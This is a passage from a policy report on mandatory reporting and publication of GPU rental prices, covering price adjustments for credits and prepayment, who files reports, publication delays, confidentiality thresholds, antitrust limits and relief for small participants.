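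Even chips of the same version differ in speed. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) describes tests at five computing centres. In a matrix multiplication test, 18% of the GPUs in the Longhorn supercomputer and 9% of those in the Summit supercomputer were 6% to 7% slower than the fastest. The tests excluded interference from jobs on neighbouring chips. Such interference could matter more in a cloud where customers rent GPUs one at a time.

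The range among rented GPUs seems to be wider. Transformer cites research by Silicon Data that found differences of up to 38% in real conditions. Silicon Data sells GPU benchmarks, so it benefits if customers worry about this. At that extreme, a customer who paid $2.60 an hour for a chip that did 38% less work than a good one would in effect be paying $4.19 for the work a good one does in an hour.

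For large jobs, the network between machines can matter more than the chips. Wei, Pradeep and Bhatele (2026), in *The Case of the Elusive Application Performance on Production GPU Supercomputers*, repeatedly ran the same four programs on 64 machines at a time for about four months. On Perlmutter, which has Nvidia chips, training a language model took up to 1.4 times as long as in the fastest run. On Frontier, which has AMD chips, a program that finds extreme weather in climate data took up to 2.6 times as long as in its fastest run, and outliers on Frontier reached 3.2 times.

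Wei and colleagues list competing traffic from other users' jobs as a major cause of such delays. One of their programs became much steadier after routine maintenance on Frontier. Both machines are public supercomputers that many researchers share, and a company with a private cluster might see much less variation. A report should therefore state the type of network and whether other customers use it.

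Measured speed would be a poor compulsory field because it can change from week to week on the same machine, and because many customers sign before the seller has installed the chips. A report can more reliably record what the contract specifies, including any speed test the seller has promised to pass.

Contracts for identical hardware can also cover different levels of service. *Could Compute Become a Commodity?*, from the newsletter formvfunction, points out that cooling, charges for moving data out and reliability terms all differ between providers. Publishers already try to adjust for some of these differences. In December 2025, Silicon Data (2025) said it had refined its adjustments for network type, cluster size, location and variation between machines. Other publishers could check or copy such adjustments only if trade reports included the same details.

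### Proposals for a standard compute unit

Separate prices for the B200 and the B300 don't show which chip gives more computing for the money. In *The Compute Market Is Building in the Wrong Order*, Friedman wants NIST, the US standards agency, to define a unit for comparing them. Each chip would get a score for arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, interconnect and energy efficiency, relative to a fixed reference. Friedman compares this with the natural gas industry, which settled on heat content after decades of trading by volume.

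Friedman's best argument concerns long contracts, which can outlast a generation of chips. There is no agreed rate for converting H100-hours to B200-hours, so a buyer and seller can't easily move an old contract to new chips, and a lender can't value a mixed fleet with one price.

There are already many proposed units. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* finds at least five meanings of "standard compute unit" and describes several related measures. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) proposes measuring output instead.

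| Proposal | What one unit means | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Kohlenberg | The weighted score of an H100 SXM | The result depends on how the formula measures each feature |
| CME and Silicon Data (May 2026) | One H100 working at 16-bit precision for an hour, with fixed conversion rates for other chips | The rates are the same for every kind of work |
| DataCanvas | An hour at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second | It counts theoretical arithmetic speed and ignores memory |
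| COIL | 20 kilowatt-hours of certified computing | A chip that does more work per kilowatt-hour gets no credit for it |
| *AI Token Futures Market* | One token from a model that reaches set test scores | Companies that train models may not produce tokens for sale |

Kohlenberg's formula illustrates how arbitrary a score can be. It gives half the weight to matrix arithmetic, a tenth to another measure of arithmetic, and a fifth each to memory size and memory bandwidth. For the H100 SXM, the calculation is

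score = 0.50 × 989 + 0.10 × 120 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.20 × 3,350 = 1,192.5

Every other chip's score is then divided by the H100's score of 1,192.5. Memory bandwidth has a weight of 20% but contributes 670 of those points, or 56%, because the formula measures it in gigabytes per second, which gives a large number. Measured in terabytes per second, it would contribute about 0.1% of the total. With the current formula, a chip identical to the H100 but with 40% more memory bandwidth would count as 1.22 units, even for a customer whose work ran no faster on it.

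Better weights would not fully solve the problem, because customers use chips differently. *Agora* explains that a model generating text quickly for a user can use nearly all of a chip's memory bandwidth while leaving its arithmetic units almost idle. Reading a long prompt does the reverse. Across workloads on one machine with eight B200s, use of individual resources varied by a factor of up to 45. Some of that range presumably reflects how busy the chips were, but it still suggests that no single exchange rate between two chips can suit every customer.

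*From Nominal Capacity*, by the company KunlunMeta Research, proposes a unit that corrects for heat, faults and network limits while the chips are running. The company compared its own published chip ratings with ratings calculated from manufacturers' data sheets. They differed by 10.5% for Nvidia's H200 and 74.2% for AMD's MI300X. For a chip that rents at $2.00 an hour, a 74.2% difference in rating could put the price per unit at either $2.00 or $1.15. KunlunMeta takes the gap as proof that data sheets are inadequate, but the gap is also a reason to be wary of KunlunMeta's ratings, because outsiders cannot reproduce them from the data sheets.

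Symmetric Research (Symres) designed its unit for lenders that want to compare the data centres securing their loans. It accounts for the mix of work, the performance lost when many GPUs work together, and energy use. The unit seems more promising for lending than for a public price record, because a lender can find out what one borrower's customers do with the chips, while a public record would have to assume an average customer.

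Units based on output go out of date quickly. *AI Token Futures Market* sets its test scores at the level GPT-4 Turbo reached in January 2024, so a token from a far more capable model in late 2026 would count the same as one from GPT-4 Turbo. S&P Global Energy publishes prices per million output tokens alongside its prices per GPU-hour. The token prices are more helpful to a company that runs a model for customers than to one that trains models.

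Amazon once sold cloud capacity on ordinary processors in units equal to a 2006 or 2007 server chip, then switched to counting virtual processors as hardware changed. The GPU futures market may be making a similar change. *From Nominal Capacity* describes a converted unit in the May 2026 plans of CME and Silicon Data, but CME Group's August contract terms price each chip separately.

In *Breadth or Depth*, 0xmoonletter discusses another writer's proposal to grade compute instead of looking for a universal unit. One grade might be H100 SXMs on a fast private network with a promise of repairs within a day. With grades, buyers can tell which rentals are similar without anyone having to decide how many H100s equal a B200.

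Reporting can start without a standard unit. Friedman accepts that a separate price series for each chip can work, and that the lack of a unit is mainly a problem for long contracts. If the reports describe the hardware accurately, anyone can convert the prices with a formula they choose and change the formula later.

### Discounts, commitments and payment in shares

Many customers buy chips as part of a larger cloud bill. If a hyperscaler takes 20% off everything, it can report the GPU price with 20% taken off. Uneven discounts are a bigger problem. David Wender of Symmetric Research told Transformer that a provider could report a high GPU price while secretly discounting storage in the same package. The customer would pay less overall, but the reported price would make the provider's chips look more valuable to its lenders.

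Suppose Northgate charges Harbour $2.60 per GPU-hour, or $1,457,664 for the year, and includes storage that it lists at $100,000. Subtracting that list price gives a GPU price of $2.42 per hour. But few large customers pay list prices, so the storage may be worth $60,000, which would make the GPU price $2.49. The report should contain the total bill, the GPU charge and the list price of anything the seller includes free or at a special discount. A regulator could then use the same method to calculate every seller's GPU price.

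Credits are similar. A credit that Harbour can spend only on its GPU bill is a price cut. A credit for other services is worth its face value only if Harbour was going to buy those services anyway, and one that expires in a month may be worth nothing. Any rental paid for entirely with promotional credits should count towards the volume of GPU-hours, but publishing its price as zero would mislead other buyers.

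A minimum spending commitment might not specify any chips. The seller should report the amount, period and discount when the customer signs, then report the rentals made under the commitment. Suppose a customer commits to spend $1 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour but needs only 320,000 hours. It still pays $1 million, or $3.125 for each hour it used. The market price was $2.50, since $1 million would have bought 400,000 hours. The unused part belongs in the confidential record, because it shows how much capacity customers are paying for and leaving idle.

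Payment in shares is the hardest case, because a private start-up's shares have no market price. If a start-up gives Northgate 2% of its shares for a year of GPUs, the companies' own valuation could make the rental look cheap or expensive. The report should state the type and number of shares, the valuation and its date, and the publisher should leave the deal out of its price averages. The same treatment would suit a deal in which a seller invests $5 million in a customer that then spends it on the seller's chips. Each contract might look normal alone, so the rental record needs to refer to the investment.

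### A worked record

At the end of its first contract, Harbour renews its rental of 64 H100s for another 8,760 hours at a headline price of $2.40. Northgate adds $50,000 of credits, and Harbour pays 20% of the headline cost in advance instead of evenly over the year. The calculation assumes that Harbour will use all the credits and applies a discount rate of 10% a year.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
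|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 64 × 8,760 | 560,640 |
| Headline cost | 560,640 × $2.40 | $1,345,536 |
| Cost after credits | $1,345,536 − $50,000 | $1,295,536 |
| Price after credits | $1,295,536 ÷ 560,640 | about $2.31 |
| Prepayment | 20% × $1,345,536 | $269,107 |
| Cost of paying early | $269,107 × 10% × half a year | $13,455 |
| Adjusted price | ($1,295,536 + $13,455) ÷ 560,640 | about $2.33 |

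The calculation uses half a year because, if Harbour paid evenly over the year, it would pay six months after the start on average. Prepaying raises the adjusted price because Harbour loses the use of the money for that time. Here, prepaying adds only 2.4 cents per GPU-hour. On a five-year contract with the same terms, Harbour would be paying two and a half years early on average, which would add about 12 cents.

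The $2.33 depends on assumptions that a regulator might reasonably change:

- If Harbour has to borrow at 20%, the adjusted price is $2.36.
- If Harbour would have spent only half the credits on something it needed, the price is $2.38.
- If the contract sets the prepayment against the final bills of the year, Harbour pays that money about 0.9 years early and the price is $2.35.
- If the credits are useless to Harbour and it borrows at 20%, the price is $2.45, which is above the headline.

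If the report contained only the $2.33, nobody could make these changes. Sellers could also choose the assumptions that suited them, so two neoclouds might report different prices for identical contracts. The report should therefore include the headline price, the credits and their conditions, the dates and amounts of payments, and an adjusted price calculated by a method the regulator sets for everyone.

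The raw terms also make reported prices easier to compare with private data. SemiAnalysis's prices for contracts of three months or more assume that the customer prepays 25%. To put Harbour's deal on the same basis, a researcher needs to know that Harbour prepaid 20%.

### The fields

The table gives a full record for a reserved contract. Small sellers could use a shorter form, and large deals may need to be published later or with a less exact size.

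| Field | Reason | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model and version | Versions with the same name differ in speed, memory and power | Public |
| Number of chips | Large and small orders can have different prices | Public, rounded for large deals |
| Interconnect, and whether other customers share it | It can greatly change how long a large job takes | Type public, detailed design confidential |
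| Region | Prices differ between regions | Country or wider region public, site confidential |
| Signing date | It shows which market conditions the price reflects | Public |
| Start date and length | Prices for short and long rentals can move differently | Public, to the nearest month |
| Interruptibility | Capacity that the seller can take back is a different product | Public |
| Service level | Customers pay for reliability and quick repairs | Broad grade public, full terms confidential |
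| Headline price or pricing formula | Every adjustment starts from it | Confidential |
| Adjusted price | Buyers can compare it across contracts | Public |
| Credits, bundled discounts, prepayment, minimum spending and shares | The regulator needs them to check or recalculate the price | Confidential |
| Identifiers for the seller and customer, and ownership links | They help reveal favouritism, market shares and deals within a group | Confidential |
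| Links to earlier records | They connect amendments and prevent double counting of resold chips | Confidential, with a public marker for wholesale deals |
| Measured speed | It varies over time, and the chips may not be installed yet | Left out, except for tests the contract requires |
| The customer's models, data and purpose | They are sensitive, and a buyer can compare prices without them | Left out |

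The headline price stays confidential because anyone who saw both it and the adjusted price could estimate how much the seller had given away in credits and other concessions. In a market with three very large sellers, that would help each of them spot the others' secret discounts. Buyers lose little, because the adjusted price is the better guide to what they should pay.

The identifiers should come from shared lists. Financial regulators already identify companies by a 20-character code, the legal entity identifier, which would prevent Northgate from appearing under three spellings. Chips need similar codes, with separate ones for the PCIe and SXM versions of the H100. Friedman suggests hardware classes and families that don't depend on the manufacturer, so that contracts can refer to them after new designs arrive. For reporting, each code should also identify the exact model, because two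 chips that look equivalent when the regulator draws up the list may later rent at very different prices.

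## Choosing who reports, and how and when prices are published

A law that defines which rentals are reportable must also specify who reports them. Existing regimes give that duty to both parties, to one party chosen by a fixed order of priority, to the seller, or to the platform where the deal takes place. For compute, the best default is probably the seller, with marketplaces reporting the rentals they host. How and when to publish prices is harder to decide, because the details that help a small buyer can also help a rival seller.

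### Four ways to assign the duty

When two bond dealers trade with each other, both must report the trade to TRACE, but only the dealer reports a trade with a customer. Having two reports lets FINRA notice when one is missing or when the prices disagree. FINRA publishes only the seller's report, but anyone who added up the raw reports would count trades between dealers twice.

Paired reports also double the number of filings, and TRACE already required too many. A firm that bought bonds in one order and divided them among thousands of client accounts had to report every allocation. Since June 2026, a firm that is both a dealer and an investment adviser has been able to send one combined report, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Streamlines Trade Reporting for Dual Broker-Dealer/Investment Advisers*. PolicyRisk's *FINRA Eases Bond Reporting* gives FINRA's estimate that full use of this option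 would cut the number of reports from about 7.6 million to 488,000. A compute rule should likewise require only one report when a company rents a block of GPUs and divides it among its departments.

American swap rules require only one party to report each swap. An exchange or similar platform reports the swaps agreed on it. For private swaps, CFTC rules put swap dealers first, then other very large swap traders, then other financial firms, then everyone else. Two parties of the same rank usually agree between themselves who reports. If Harbour Biotech buys a swap from a dealer, the dealer reports it. These rules avoid duplicate reports and give the work to the firm with the better systems, but they leave no second report to check the first against. CME, DTCC Data Repository and KOR Reporting say that a repository can't judge which party to a disputed swap is right, and may have no connection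 with one of them.

The EU has a simpler order for deciding who publishes off-venue trades in bonds and some other instruments. The duty to publish used to depend on whether an investment firm was a "systematic internaliser", roughly one that regularly traded with clients on its own account. Many firms volunteered for that status and its other obligations so that their clients wouldn't have to report (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2025). Since 3 February 2025, the duty has depended on which firms have registered as designated publishing entities. Under ESMA's *Article 21a Designated publishing entities*, the EU law on the subject, a firm registers for particular classes of instrument. If only one party to a trade has registered, that party publishes it. If both or neither have registered, the seller publishes it. BNP Paribas' *MiFID II Designated Reporter and Designated Publishing Entity Regimes*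 (2024) sets out the same order for Britain, where a registration covers every type of instrument.

A register lets both firms find out before they trade which of them must report. If a compute rule instead based the duty on which party was "larger" or "more sophisticated", firms would argue over it, and sometimes both or neither would report.

FERC's *Electric Quarterly Reports (EQR)* explains that the seller is responsible for reporting US electricity sales each quarter. Most buyers don't file a matching record, so an omitted sale can be hard to spot. Electricity that is resold once appears in the reports twice, because both sales are real.

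FERC updated the system in March 2026. *Filing Process and Data Collection for the Electric Quarterly Report* (2026) says that whoever holds title to the electricity must report its sale. A trade group for power producers wanted whoever receives the payment to report instead. It described a case in which the buyer owns the electricity on paper, but the generator delivers it to the grid operator and collects the money. FERC left that case for a later conference, which suggests that even a simple "the seller reports" rule needs to define the seller.

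The average electricity seller spends about 18 hours on each quarterly report, at a total cost of $7,457 a year. FERC expects its new data fields to raise that to 20 hours per report and $8,240 a year, or about $30 million a year for all 3,672 filers. A new file format will add between $412 and $5,974 per seller in the first year, depending on whether the seller has nothing new to report, fills in a template or builds its own software. These are averages, and a neocloud with 30 contracts would probably spend much less on similar reports than a hyperscaler with thousands.

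In EU energy markets, companies report marketplace trades to ACER through the marketplace, which must offer its members a reporting service if they ask. The marketplace's software already records every order and trade, so few go unreported, and each appears only once unless the parties also report it. But a marketplace can't see side payments or related contracts. PJM, an American grid operator, similarly told FERC that it had limited visibility into some contract details that electricity sellers must report.

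FERC now requires grid operators to prepare sales data for the sellers in their markets, although the sellers remain responsible for filing the data and for its accuracy. FERC estimates that this will cost $8,240 in the first year for each of the five operators that already produce such data and $82,400 for the one that doesn't. Even $82,400 is small if hundreds of sellers use the data.

| Who reports | Working example | Missing reports | Double counting | Cost |
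|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties | TRACE, between dealers | Easy to spot, because one half of a pair is absent | Certain unless the database matches the pairs | Highest, since two firms do the work |
| One party, by priority | US swaps; EU bond publication | Hard to spot | Low if the order is clear | Falls mostly on specialist firms |
| Seller | US electricity sales | Hard to spot unless the buyer also keeps public records | Resold capacity appears more than once | Falls on every seller, large or small |
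| Platform | EU energy marketplaces | Rare for trades on the platform | Low if the parties don't also report | High for each platform, low for each trade |

### Who would report four compute deals

In a direct cloud contract, such as Harbour's one-year rental from Northgate, the seller should report. Northgate has the price, the invoices and dozens of similar contracts, while Harbour might sign one a year. The repository could still let Harbour check the record and flag mistakes, which would provide some of the benefit of a second report without a second form. For the very largest contracts, making both parties report would be worth the extra work. An AI lab that commits $10 billion can handle the paperwork, and a mismatch might reveal a discount that one party had left out.

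Suppose a broker finds a start-up a cluster of 1,024 B200s at a neocloud. If the broker only introduces the two and collects a fee, the neocloud should report the rental, name the broker and include the fee. If the broker rents the cluster itself and sublets it at a higher price, there are two rentals, and the broker is the seller in the second. A version of FERC's title test would separate the two cases by defining the seller as whoever holds the right to use the chips and passes it on for payment.

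The platform should report marketplace rentals as daily totals, which suit on-demand deals. It must also identify each host confidentially. Otherwise, a company that lists its GPUs on three marketplaces would look like three competing sellers, and a regulator would underestimate how concentrated the market is.

The rules need a backup for cross-border resales that the reseller doesn't report. Suppose a neocloud in Texas rents 2,000 GPUs to a reseller in Singapore, which rents 500 of them to a company in Berlin. The neocloud reports the first rental to the American repository. If American law covers all chips in the United States and European law covers all customers in Europe, the second rental belongs in both the American and European repositories. The reseller should report it, but both governments may be unable to make a company in Singapore do so. The Berlin customer would then have to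 report the rental to the European repository. For the American repository, American law could require the neocloud to collect the details from the reseller, as a condition of their contract.

The same 500 GPUs would now appear in three records. The two governments could avoid counting them as 1,500 by giving the second rental the same transaction number in both databases and linking it to the first rental. Swap repositories already use shared transaction numbers.

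The order of priority for compute could therefore be short. If a trade goes through a marketplace, the marketplace would report it. Otherwise the seller would, and the customer would report only if the law can't reach the seller.

### How bond regulators time publication

The deadline for reporting a deal and the time of its publication are separate choices, though TRACE sets them close together for corporate bonds. Dealers must report trades as soon as practicable and within 15 minutes, and FINRA's *TRACE Reporting Timeframes* says the reports are published immediately.

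FINRA protects large trades by hiding their exact size at first. A trade of more than $5 million in an investment-grade bond appears as "5MM+", and one of more than $1 million in a riskier bond as "1MM+", but the price is still visible. FINRA publishes the full volume only in daily totals, and releases the exact size of each trade after a delay meant to stop readers from working out investors' positions and strategies. The delay was 18 months until the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change to Reduce the Delay Period* cut the minimum to six months.

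In September 2024 the SEC approved a one-minute deadline for reporting fully electronic trades, but FINRA never introduced it. A year later the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change to Amend FINRA Rule 6730* (2025) let FINRA keep its 15-minute deadline. Dealers had pointed out that most reports already arrived within a minute (82.9%, by FINRA's earlier count) and that one large order could involve tens of thousands of allocations. The investment firm Dimensional replied that markets work better when everyone gets information evenly and in real time.

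European regulators rely on deferrals, and often delay the price as well as the size. Since 2 March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1246* (2025) has required publication within five minutes unless a trade qualifies for a delay. The longest delays for investment-grade corporate bonds in euros, pounds or dollars are:

| Total value of the bond issue | Size of the trade | Price published by | Size published by |
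|---|---|---|---|
| €500 million or more | €1.5 million to €7.5 million | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| €500 million or more | €7.5 million to €15 million | End of the next trading day | One week |
| €500 million or more | €15 million or more | Four weeks | Four weeks |
| Under €500 million | €0.5 million to €2 million | End of the same day | End of the same day |
| Under €500 million | €2 million to €5 million | End of the second trading day | Two weeks |
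| Under €500 million | €5 million or more | Four weeks | Four weeks |

A €20 million trade in a large issue can therefore stay completely hidden for four weeks. TRACE would publish the price of a similar trade within 15 minutes and show its size as "5MM+".

National regulators can also allow extra delays of up to six months for their own country's government bonds, and can have trades published as weekly averages in the meantime. They have been cautious in using these powers. In February, ESMA (2026), the EU's securities regulator, announced only one extra delay, which lets firms withhold the size of medium trades in the most heavily traded bonds until the end of the day.

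Companies take days or weeks to negotiate most compute contracts, so reports don't need to be due within minutes. Sellers could report each contract within a week of signing, and marketplaces could send their totals the next day. A longer deadline can improve accuracy. FERC plans to give electricity sellers four months after each quarter to report, instead of one, because final figures often arrive late and force them to file again. The change depends on new software, and as of November FERC (2026) had set no timetable for it. Compute sellers would have less reason to wait, because their contracts state the price at signing.

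### What a large compute deal gives away

The best argument for delaying publication is that it protects buyers who have not finished buying. Suppose an AI lab needs 48,000 GB300s and plans to rent them in four equal parts from different sellers. It signs the first contract at $4.00 per GPU-hour. If a public record then shows a contract for 12,000 GB300s starting in June, the other sellers can guess who the buyer is and that it will soon want more. If they hold out for an extra 10 cents per GPU-hour, the remaining 36,000 chips will cost the lab another $31.5 million a year.

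The record could also reveal the lab's plans. A large block of tightly connected chips with a June start suggests a new training run, and competitors might infer a new kind of product from a change of region or chip. Some of this information already becomes public through the press, which has reported Anthropic's commitments to Nscale and Lambda, but a total in dollars doesn't give the hourly price, the chip or the start date.

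Sellers make a similar case about spare capacity. If Northgate rents out 8,000 GPUs starting next week at $1.90, when others charge $2.60, publishing the trade shows everyone that it had empty racks. The next customer will ask for $1.90 too. This is a weaker reason for secrecy, because customers gain what Northgate loses. It becomes stronger if expecting publication stops Northgate from offering the discount at all, which is the main danger in a market with few sellers.

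Bond dealers have long asked for delays on similar grounds. In 2019 FINRA sought comments on a pilot that would have raised the size caps and delayed publication of the largest corporate bond trades by 48 hours, but TRACE has no such delay today. In Europe, ICMA (2025), an association of bond market firms, objected to publishing the prices of complex securitised products after two days, because these products rarely trade and only institutions buy them. A bond dealer needs a delay long enough to resell what it has bought. Similarly, a compute deferral would have to last until the lab had signed its other three contracts, which could take months.

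Months of delay would remove much of the benefit. Over the winter of 2025–26, SemiAnalysis's prices for one-year H100 contracts rose by about 13 cents a month. At that rate, a start-up could allow for the error in a price published after four weeks, but after six months the price would be about 78 cents out of date. The start-up would then either waste time demanding a price no seller would accept or ignore the record. Large sellers and brokers would still know the current price from their own deals, so a long delay would widen their advantage.

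Delaying publication also does little to prevent collusion, as the Danish concrete case showed. One-year compute contracts change slowly, so a seller could still find a rival's discount three months later and respond to it.

Hiding the size therefore looks better than hiding the price for most compute contracts. A regulator could publish deals of up to 1,000 GPUs in weekly batches and show anything larger as "1,000+", with a wide region and the start date rounded to a quarter. It could delay publishing prices for the larger deals by four weeks. The regulator would need to revise these starting numbers as clusters grow. The CFTC has to recalculate its size caps for swaps at least once a year, and the repositories complain about the cost of keeping up with the changes.

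None of this would hide the identity of the customer for a cluster of 24,000 GB300s. The regulator should keep the record of that deal confidential and include its price in an average only if the average also covers enough other deals.

### The 3/70/20 guideline

US meat packers reported their livestock prices voluntarily until 2001. During the 1990s, a few packers came to dominate the industry, and more sales moved into private arrangements that the voluntary reports didn't cover, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Livestock Mandatory Reporting Act*. Congress made most of the reporting compulsory, but the law requires the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to protect the identities and proprietary business information of the companies involved (U.S. Code, *General provisions*, 2017), so the USDA has spent 25 years deciding which averages are safe to publish.

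At first the USDA used a 3/60 rule. It published a figure only if at least three companies had supplied the data and none had supplied more than 60%. In August 2001 it changed the guideline, as USDA (2001) announced. The current version in USDA's *Confidentiality Guidelines for the Livestock Mandatory Reporting Program* has three tests, all measured over the most recent 60 days:

- At least three companies must supply data at least half the time.
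- No company may supply more than 70% of the data.
- No company may be the only one reporting more than 20% of the time.

Because the tests cover 60 days, the USDA can publish a figure on a day when only one packer bought cattle, provided this doesn't happen too often. Under the 3/60 rule, it could not have published one.

In a hypothetical market for one-year B300 rentals in northern Europe, four sellers rent out a million GPU-hours over 60 days, and one of them, Northgate, supplies 80% of those hours.

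| Seller | Share of GPU-hours | Days on which it reports a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate | 80% | 100% |
| Seller B | 10% | 70% |
| Seller C | 6% | 60% |
| Seller D | 4% | 20% |

The market passes the first test because Northgate, B and C all report on at least half the days. It also passes the third if Northgate is the only seller reporting on 10% of days. But it fails the second because 80% is above the 70% limit, so the regulator can't publish the average.

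Leaving Northgate out would not help. B, C and D would then have 50%, 30% and 20% of the remaining volume, which satisfies the second test, but only B and C report often enough to satisfy the first. An average that ignored four-fifths of the market would also mislead buyers.

USDA's *3/70/20 Confidentiality Guideline*, a set of slides, describes how the department publishes more data by merging regions, producing national reports and using rolling averages. Merging regions would work in this example. Suppose sellers also rent out a million GPU-hours in southern Europe, of which Northgate supplies 20%. Northgate's share of the combined market is 50%, so the regulator can publish a European average. A customer in Stockholm gets a less precise price instead of none. A rolling average would smooth out days with few deals, but it wouldn't change Northgate's 80% share.

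The regulator might also publish how many GPU-hours sellers rented out across Europe and the range of contract lengths. It should not publish northern volumes by seller or the highest and lowest northern prices, since one of those prices would often be Northgate's.

### How a rival could work out a hidden price

Suppose the regulator published the northern average anyway, at $2.66. Seller B knows that it charged $2.90 for its own 10% of the market. It doesn't know what C and D charged for their combined 10%, but it has heard quotes between $2.60 and $3.00. If x is their average price, then Northgate's average price is

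Northgate's price = (2.66 − 0.10 × 2.90 − 0.10 × x) ÷ 0.80

Northgate's price works out to about $2.64 if x is $2.60 and about $2.59 if x is $3.00, so Seller B has found the price to within five cents without seeing any of Northgate's contracts.

Suppressing the northern figure may not be enough to prevent this. If the regulator published a European average of $2.74 and a southern average of $2.82, and the two regions had equal volumes, anyone could calculate the northern average:

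2 × $2.74 − $2.82 = $2.66

Statisticians prevent this by withholding a second figure, in this case the southern average. Buyers in the south then lose a price that would have been safe to publish alone, so the regulator has to decide which breakdowns matter most before it publishes any.

Rolling averages can reveal prices in a similar way. If every week has the same volume and a four-week average rises from $2.60 to $2.65 when a new week replaces the oldest one, the new week's price was 20 cents higher than the old one's. A rival that knew the old price could calculate the new one.

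An average that passes the 3/70/20 tests could still help sellers coordinate, because the tests are designed only to protect individual companies' data. Suppose the regulator created a category for the three largest hyperscalers, and each company's share of it matched its share of their combined cloud revenue. AWS would have about 43%, Microsoft 31% and Google 26%, which meets the 70% limit. With only three sellers in the average, each could subtract its own deals and see at once if the other two had begun to cut prices.

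For compute, the tests should therefore be stricter, perhaps requiring at least five sellers, none with a share above 25% or 30%. The regulator should combine the shares of companies under common ownership. It should also apply a similar test to customers, because one AI lab could account for most of the long contracts in a category. Many prices would then go unpublished. Common chips rented from neoclouds would probably pass, but most of the hyperscalers' largest contracts would not. FINRA accepts similar gaps for some mortgage securities. It publishes averages of trades of $1 million or more only if there were at least five trades, reported by at least two firms.

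### Antitrust law on exchanging prices

American law has no general ban on competitors exchanging prices, but the practice is risky in concentrated markets. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against cardboard box makers that had told one another their latest prices on request. In 1978 it said that such exchanges were not automatically illegal, and that courts should consider the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged.

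For many years companies in health care and other industries relied on a "safety zone" in the federal agencies' health care guidance. A price survey was normally safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each figure and none supplied more than 25% of it. The Justice Department withdrew that guidance in February 2023 and the FTC followed in July. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The withdrawals didn't make price surveys illegal, but meeting the old tests no longer gave companies the same assurance. The tests remain a useful minimum for a regulator deciding what to publish.

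The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more detailed. They treat exchanging intended future prices as one of the most serious kinds of violation, which regulators can punish without proving that prices rose. Sharing averages that conceal each company's figures is much less likely to break the rules, unless the market has very few sellers. The guidelines set no age at which data become harmless, because that depends partly on how often companies negotiate their prices. A three-month-old price may be out of date for GPUs rented by the hour but still in force under a three-year contract.

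These rules mainly affect voluntary schemes. If several neoclouds set up their own price database, they would need to keep details of recent individual deals from one another's sales staff, and using an outside index publisher would not automatically protect them. A company that sends its contracts to a regulator because the law requires it has not made an agreement with its rivals, but it could still break the law by discussing the published prices with them.

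A deal signed in December for chips delivered the following September is a completed transaction, and publishing its price would help anyone planning a rental for that autumn. But rivals would also learn what the seller is charging while capacity for that period is still unsold. The safest approach is to publish prices for contracts that start in the future only in averages that pass the stricter tests, and to leave sellers' planned list prices out of the reporting system.

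## Adapting the rules to small and non-specialist participants

Small participants may have to file trade reports, rely on the prices that regulators publish from them, or both. Owners who rent out a few machines need relief from paperwork, while start-ups, universities and individuals who rent GPUs need prices they can use without a purchasing department. Some participants have both needs, such as a start-up that sublets half its cluster when a project ends.

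### Who the small participants are

The smallest renters use much cheaper hardware than the H100s and B200s in most price indexes. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a study of the cryptocurrency Pearl, reports median Vast.ai prices for May 2026 of $0.18 per GPU-hour for budget cards, mostly gaming models, and $4.04 for H100s and H200s. An independent researcher who rents a budget card for 100 hours a month would therefore spend about $18.

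Universities often get computing time without paying for it. *AquiLLM* (2026) describes an astronomy project that ran on a single H100 at Jetstream2, an American academic cloud. Each hour on the chip used 128 "service units" from an allocation awarded by a research programme. Awarded time has no price, so a reporting rule should leave it out. If a university sells spare time to companies, the rule should apply to it as it does to any other seller.

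Small suppliers include people who list a few idle machines on a marketplace. Zang and Andrade argue that the upfront cost of taking part is one reason so much privately owned hardware stays idle. A reporting duty would add to that cost.

Nobody has counted any of these groups. The CFTC asked how many separate parties trade in each type of compute deal, and whether retail users of these markets need special protection.

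### Volume thresholds in energy markets

FERC (2026) exempts small American gas traders from its annual form. A company must file only if its reportable purchases or its reportable sales reached 2.2 million MMBtu in the year (an MMBtu is a million British thermal units, a measure of heat). FERC doesn't add the two together, so a company that bought 2 million MMBtu and sold 2 million doesn't have to file. A company that reaches the threshold on either side must report both. For example, one that bought 3 million MMBtu and sold 2 million must report its sales as well as its purchases.

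FERC set the threshold at one ten-thousandth of American gas consumption. In Order No. 704-A (2008), it defended the low figure by pointing out that a small trader could still have a large effect on prices if it did all its business in one place. Copano Energy, a gas company, had proposed a national threshold ten times higher, plus a second test that would cover any company with 5% of the sales at a trading hub. FERC kept its single threshold, partly because nobody yet knew which companies mattered in local markets.

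A compute regulator would at first lack the same information. But after a year of reports, it would know roughly how many GPU-hours sellers rent out on each type of chip. It could then add a version of Copano's second test, for example 5% of rentals of a particular chip.

The limit for American electricity sellers looks far more generous, but it applies only to "non-public utilities", mainly cooperatives and government-owned utilities outside FERC's usual authority. A small private company that FERC regulates does not qualify. According to FindLaw's *Electric Quarterly Reports*, the limit exempts sellers with annual wholesale sales of 4 million megawatt-hours or less, averaged over three years, which is the output of a 457-megawatt power station running all year. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) has the same figure, so FERC has not changed it for more than a decade.

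Under the EU's 2014 rules for carrying out REMIT, its energy market law, a company with no more than 10 megawatts of generating capacity doesn't have to report electricity it sells outside an organised marketplace unless ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, asks for the contracts. The limit for a gas production facility is 20 megawatts. This kind of exemption suits a new market because the regulator can investigate an odd price without collecting every small contract in advance.

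All of these numbers would need adjusting for compute. A 10-megawatt data centre holds roughly 4,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and a neocloud of that size is not small. Long averaging periods are also risky in a market that grows this quickly. For a new seller such as SpaceX, a three-year average would count only about a third of its first year's sales. A compute threshold should therefore use sales from the past 12 months.

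The reporting threshold should also count affiliates' trading together. FERC lets gas companies in the same group report separately or jointly, which appears to let a group stay below the threshold by splitting its trading among subsidiaries. A neocloud that owned each of its data centres through a different company could do the same.

### Reporting by the larger party or the platform

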